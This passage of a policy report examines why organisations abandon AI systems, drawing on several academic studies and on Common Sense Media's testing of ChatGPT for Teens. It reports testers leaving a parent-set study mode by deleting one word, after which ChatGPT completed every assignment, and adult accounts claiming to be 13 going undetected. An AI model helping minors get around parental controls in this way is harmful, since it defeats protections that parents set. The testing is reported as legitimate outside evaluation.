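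The company cited news reports and regulators' questions when it explained its decision. It had no obvious commercial reason to turn away users, though minors made up only about a tenth of them. Legal risk was very likely the main cause, but advocacy was part of that cause, because parents and their lawyers created much of the risk by suing and helped to interest legislators by speaking in public. The effect of Common Sense Media's report is much harder to determine. The company eventually did what the report had recommended six months earlier, but the families' lawsuits and the proposed ban also gave it reasons to do so.

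Teenagers could still use some other features, such as making stories and videos. The restriction also works only if the company can tell who is under 18, which OpenAI found difficult when it planned ChatGPT's adult mode.

### Studies of many withdrawn systems

A famous case can be unusual, so three groups of researchers have collected larger numbers. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, examined 40 public cases in which an organisation gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. The researchers read the documents on each case and grouped what they found by theme. They divided the typical campaign into six phases:

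1. Discovery: somebody notices the system or its effects.
2. Diagnosis: people investigate what is wrong and who is responsible.
3. Dissemination: they spread the findings.
4. Dialogue: critics and the organisation argue over what to do.
5. Decision: the organisation chooses whether to give up the system.
6. Death: it takes the system out of use.

Campaigns often return to an earlier phase. The Rekognition campaign, for example, alternated between new tests and new arguments with Amazon for two years. The phases usefully describe how a campaign succeeds, but they cannot predict whether one will, because the researchers chose only cases that ended in abandonment. The campaign against Project Nimbus, for example, went through discovery, dissemination and a bitter dialogue, but Google kept the contract.

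In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They looked more closely at fraud detection, child welfare and policing. Agencies often had several reasons for stopping, including doubts that the system worked, lawsuits, protests, hostile press coverage and critical official reviews.

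Courts can be especially useful to people contesting a government's system, because they can win by showing a judge that the system is unlawful, without persuading the government that it is a bad idea. In February 2020, civil society groups won a case in a Dutch court against SyRI, which combined government records to look for possible benefit fraud. The court stopped SyRI because the law behind it did not protect privacy well enough.

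Chappidi and Singh's study is the broadest. To decide what to look for, they reviewed academic and other writing on why organisations give up AI and sorted the reasons into six categories. They then searched the incident database for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", found 143 cases, and excluded 52 that did not involve AI or in which the organisation had kept or restored the system. Ethical concerns featured heavily in the remaining 91 cases, with bias and privacy each coming up in 41.

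The study does not report how often the categories occurred together, but its totals show the minimum overlap. Only 10 of the 91 cases did not involve an ethical concern, so at least 27 of the 37 cases involving legal concerns must also have involved ethical ones. The table applies the same calculation to the other categories.

| Reason for abandonment | Public database (of 91) | Of these, cases that also involved ethics | Practitioner survey (of 17) |
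|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or protest from outsiders, users or staff | 45 | At least 35 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | At least 27 | 1 |
| Technical trouble, including poor performance | 23 | At least 13 | 14 |
| Changes of strategy and other organisational reasons | 10 | No minimum | 9 |
| Cost, time or expertise | 4 | No minimum | 9 |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals for several of these categories, such as 48 cases of feedback instead of 45, but the pattern is the same. An ethical objection in the public record usually appears alongside another possible reason for ending the system, most often protest or a legal problem and less often poor performance.

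A protest is also not entirely separate from the concern that prompted it. Chappidi and Singh counted feedback separately to capture cases in which the organisation took a concern seriously only once people complained about it. For example, a system may have been biased for years before users objected on social media. The bias led to the protest, which then led the company to act.

One researcher did most of the sorting, using whatever news coverage existed. The study therefore shows which reasons were reported, but it is much weaker evidence of which one was decisive.

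### Why deployers and developers withdraw for different reasons

Most deployers can drop an AI system and continue their main work, as a city's police force can without face recognition. If the system also performs badly or costs too much, an ethical objection may be enough to end a trial that few people want to defend. Public bodies also answer to voters and must obey laws on fair treatment, which gives campaigners more ways to challenge them.

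Developers stand to lose more from withdrawing a system, so they usually stop serving a particular customer or group of users instead. Google let one contract lapse, Amazon excluded the police, and Character.AI excluded minors, but none of them withdrew the underlying AI entirely.

An organisation that stops building an AI system may buy one instead. In three of the cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey, the organisation realised that outsourcing the work would be cheaper or easier. The people affected might then face much the same system, which could be harder to examine because of the supplier's trade secrets.

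Some withdrawn systems also return. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later operated them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several practitioners in the survey expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff. If a system is withdrawn because it is too expensive or inaccurate, campaigners may therefore have to oppose it again when it becomes cheaper and more accurate.

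### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders now have a chance to affect a much larger product, ChatGPT. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users it believes are 13 to 17. On 7 October Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

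The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| Share of those 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
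| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in the third row is about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying, especially for prompts about depression, where the rate dropped from 63% to 3%. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. The institute also found that ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, and its clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound.

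Parental alerts caused the sharpest disagreement. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts between them. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

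OpenAI has a different explanation. It told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. This would also explain why the older accounts produced alerts. However, the institute found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer. It has not published how many. Repeating the test on accounts linked the day before would probably settle the matter, and either side could do it.

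Some other disagreements are about what the product should do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide a student through homework without giving the answers. Testers left this study mode by deleting one word from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said it had deliberately let teenagers leave the mode, after consulting education experts and teenagers.

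The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would detect a child using an adult's account. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The company says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections.

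OpenAI responded to the finding on hotlines by saying that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. OpenAI is much better placed than the institute to measure this, but the institute complains that the company has published no safety data that outsiders could check on individual features. A company can always respond to tests that campaigners run without its permission by citing figures that only it can see.

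The institute criticised OpenAI in this case even though the OpenAI Foundation provides part of its funding, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media also takes money from other technology companies that it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised, watchdog group says* (2026).

OpenAI has not accepted the institute's main demand. On 5 November it was still disputing the findings, in a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). The clearest change so far is a small one to a help page, which OpenAI updated to mention the three-hour delay after reviewing a draft of the report. The report almost certainly prompted the update.

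OpenAI later announced wider changes. It restricted what teenagers can learn about weapons, began using more signals to estimate users' ages and promised to tell parents if it suspends a teenager's account over repeated discussions of violence. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT stringe sui minori* attributes the changes partly to Common Sense Media's criticism, but quotes nobody from OpenAI saying so. The age estimates address one of the institute's complaints, but the weapons limits address none of them. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* links the changes to a wrongful death lawsuit and to Altman's apology for not alerting police to a user's chats in connection with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

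The lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October are another likely cause. The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and pay penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They filed a week after the rating but almost certainly began preparing the coordinated lawsuits before it. OpenAI has reason to take the lawsuits seriously because Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

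Character.AI took six months to do what Common Sense Media had recommended, so OpenAI's refusal may not be final. But teenagers also use ChatGPT for schoolwork, and OpenAI has built a product to keep them. It is more likely to fix the features than to exclude roughly 100 million young users. The institute asked OpenAI to put the time of the conversation in each parental alert and to remove a button labelled "Show me the answer" from the study mode. If OpenAI makes those changes, the institute will have a much better claim to credit than it has for a general tightening of the rules.
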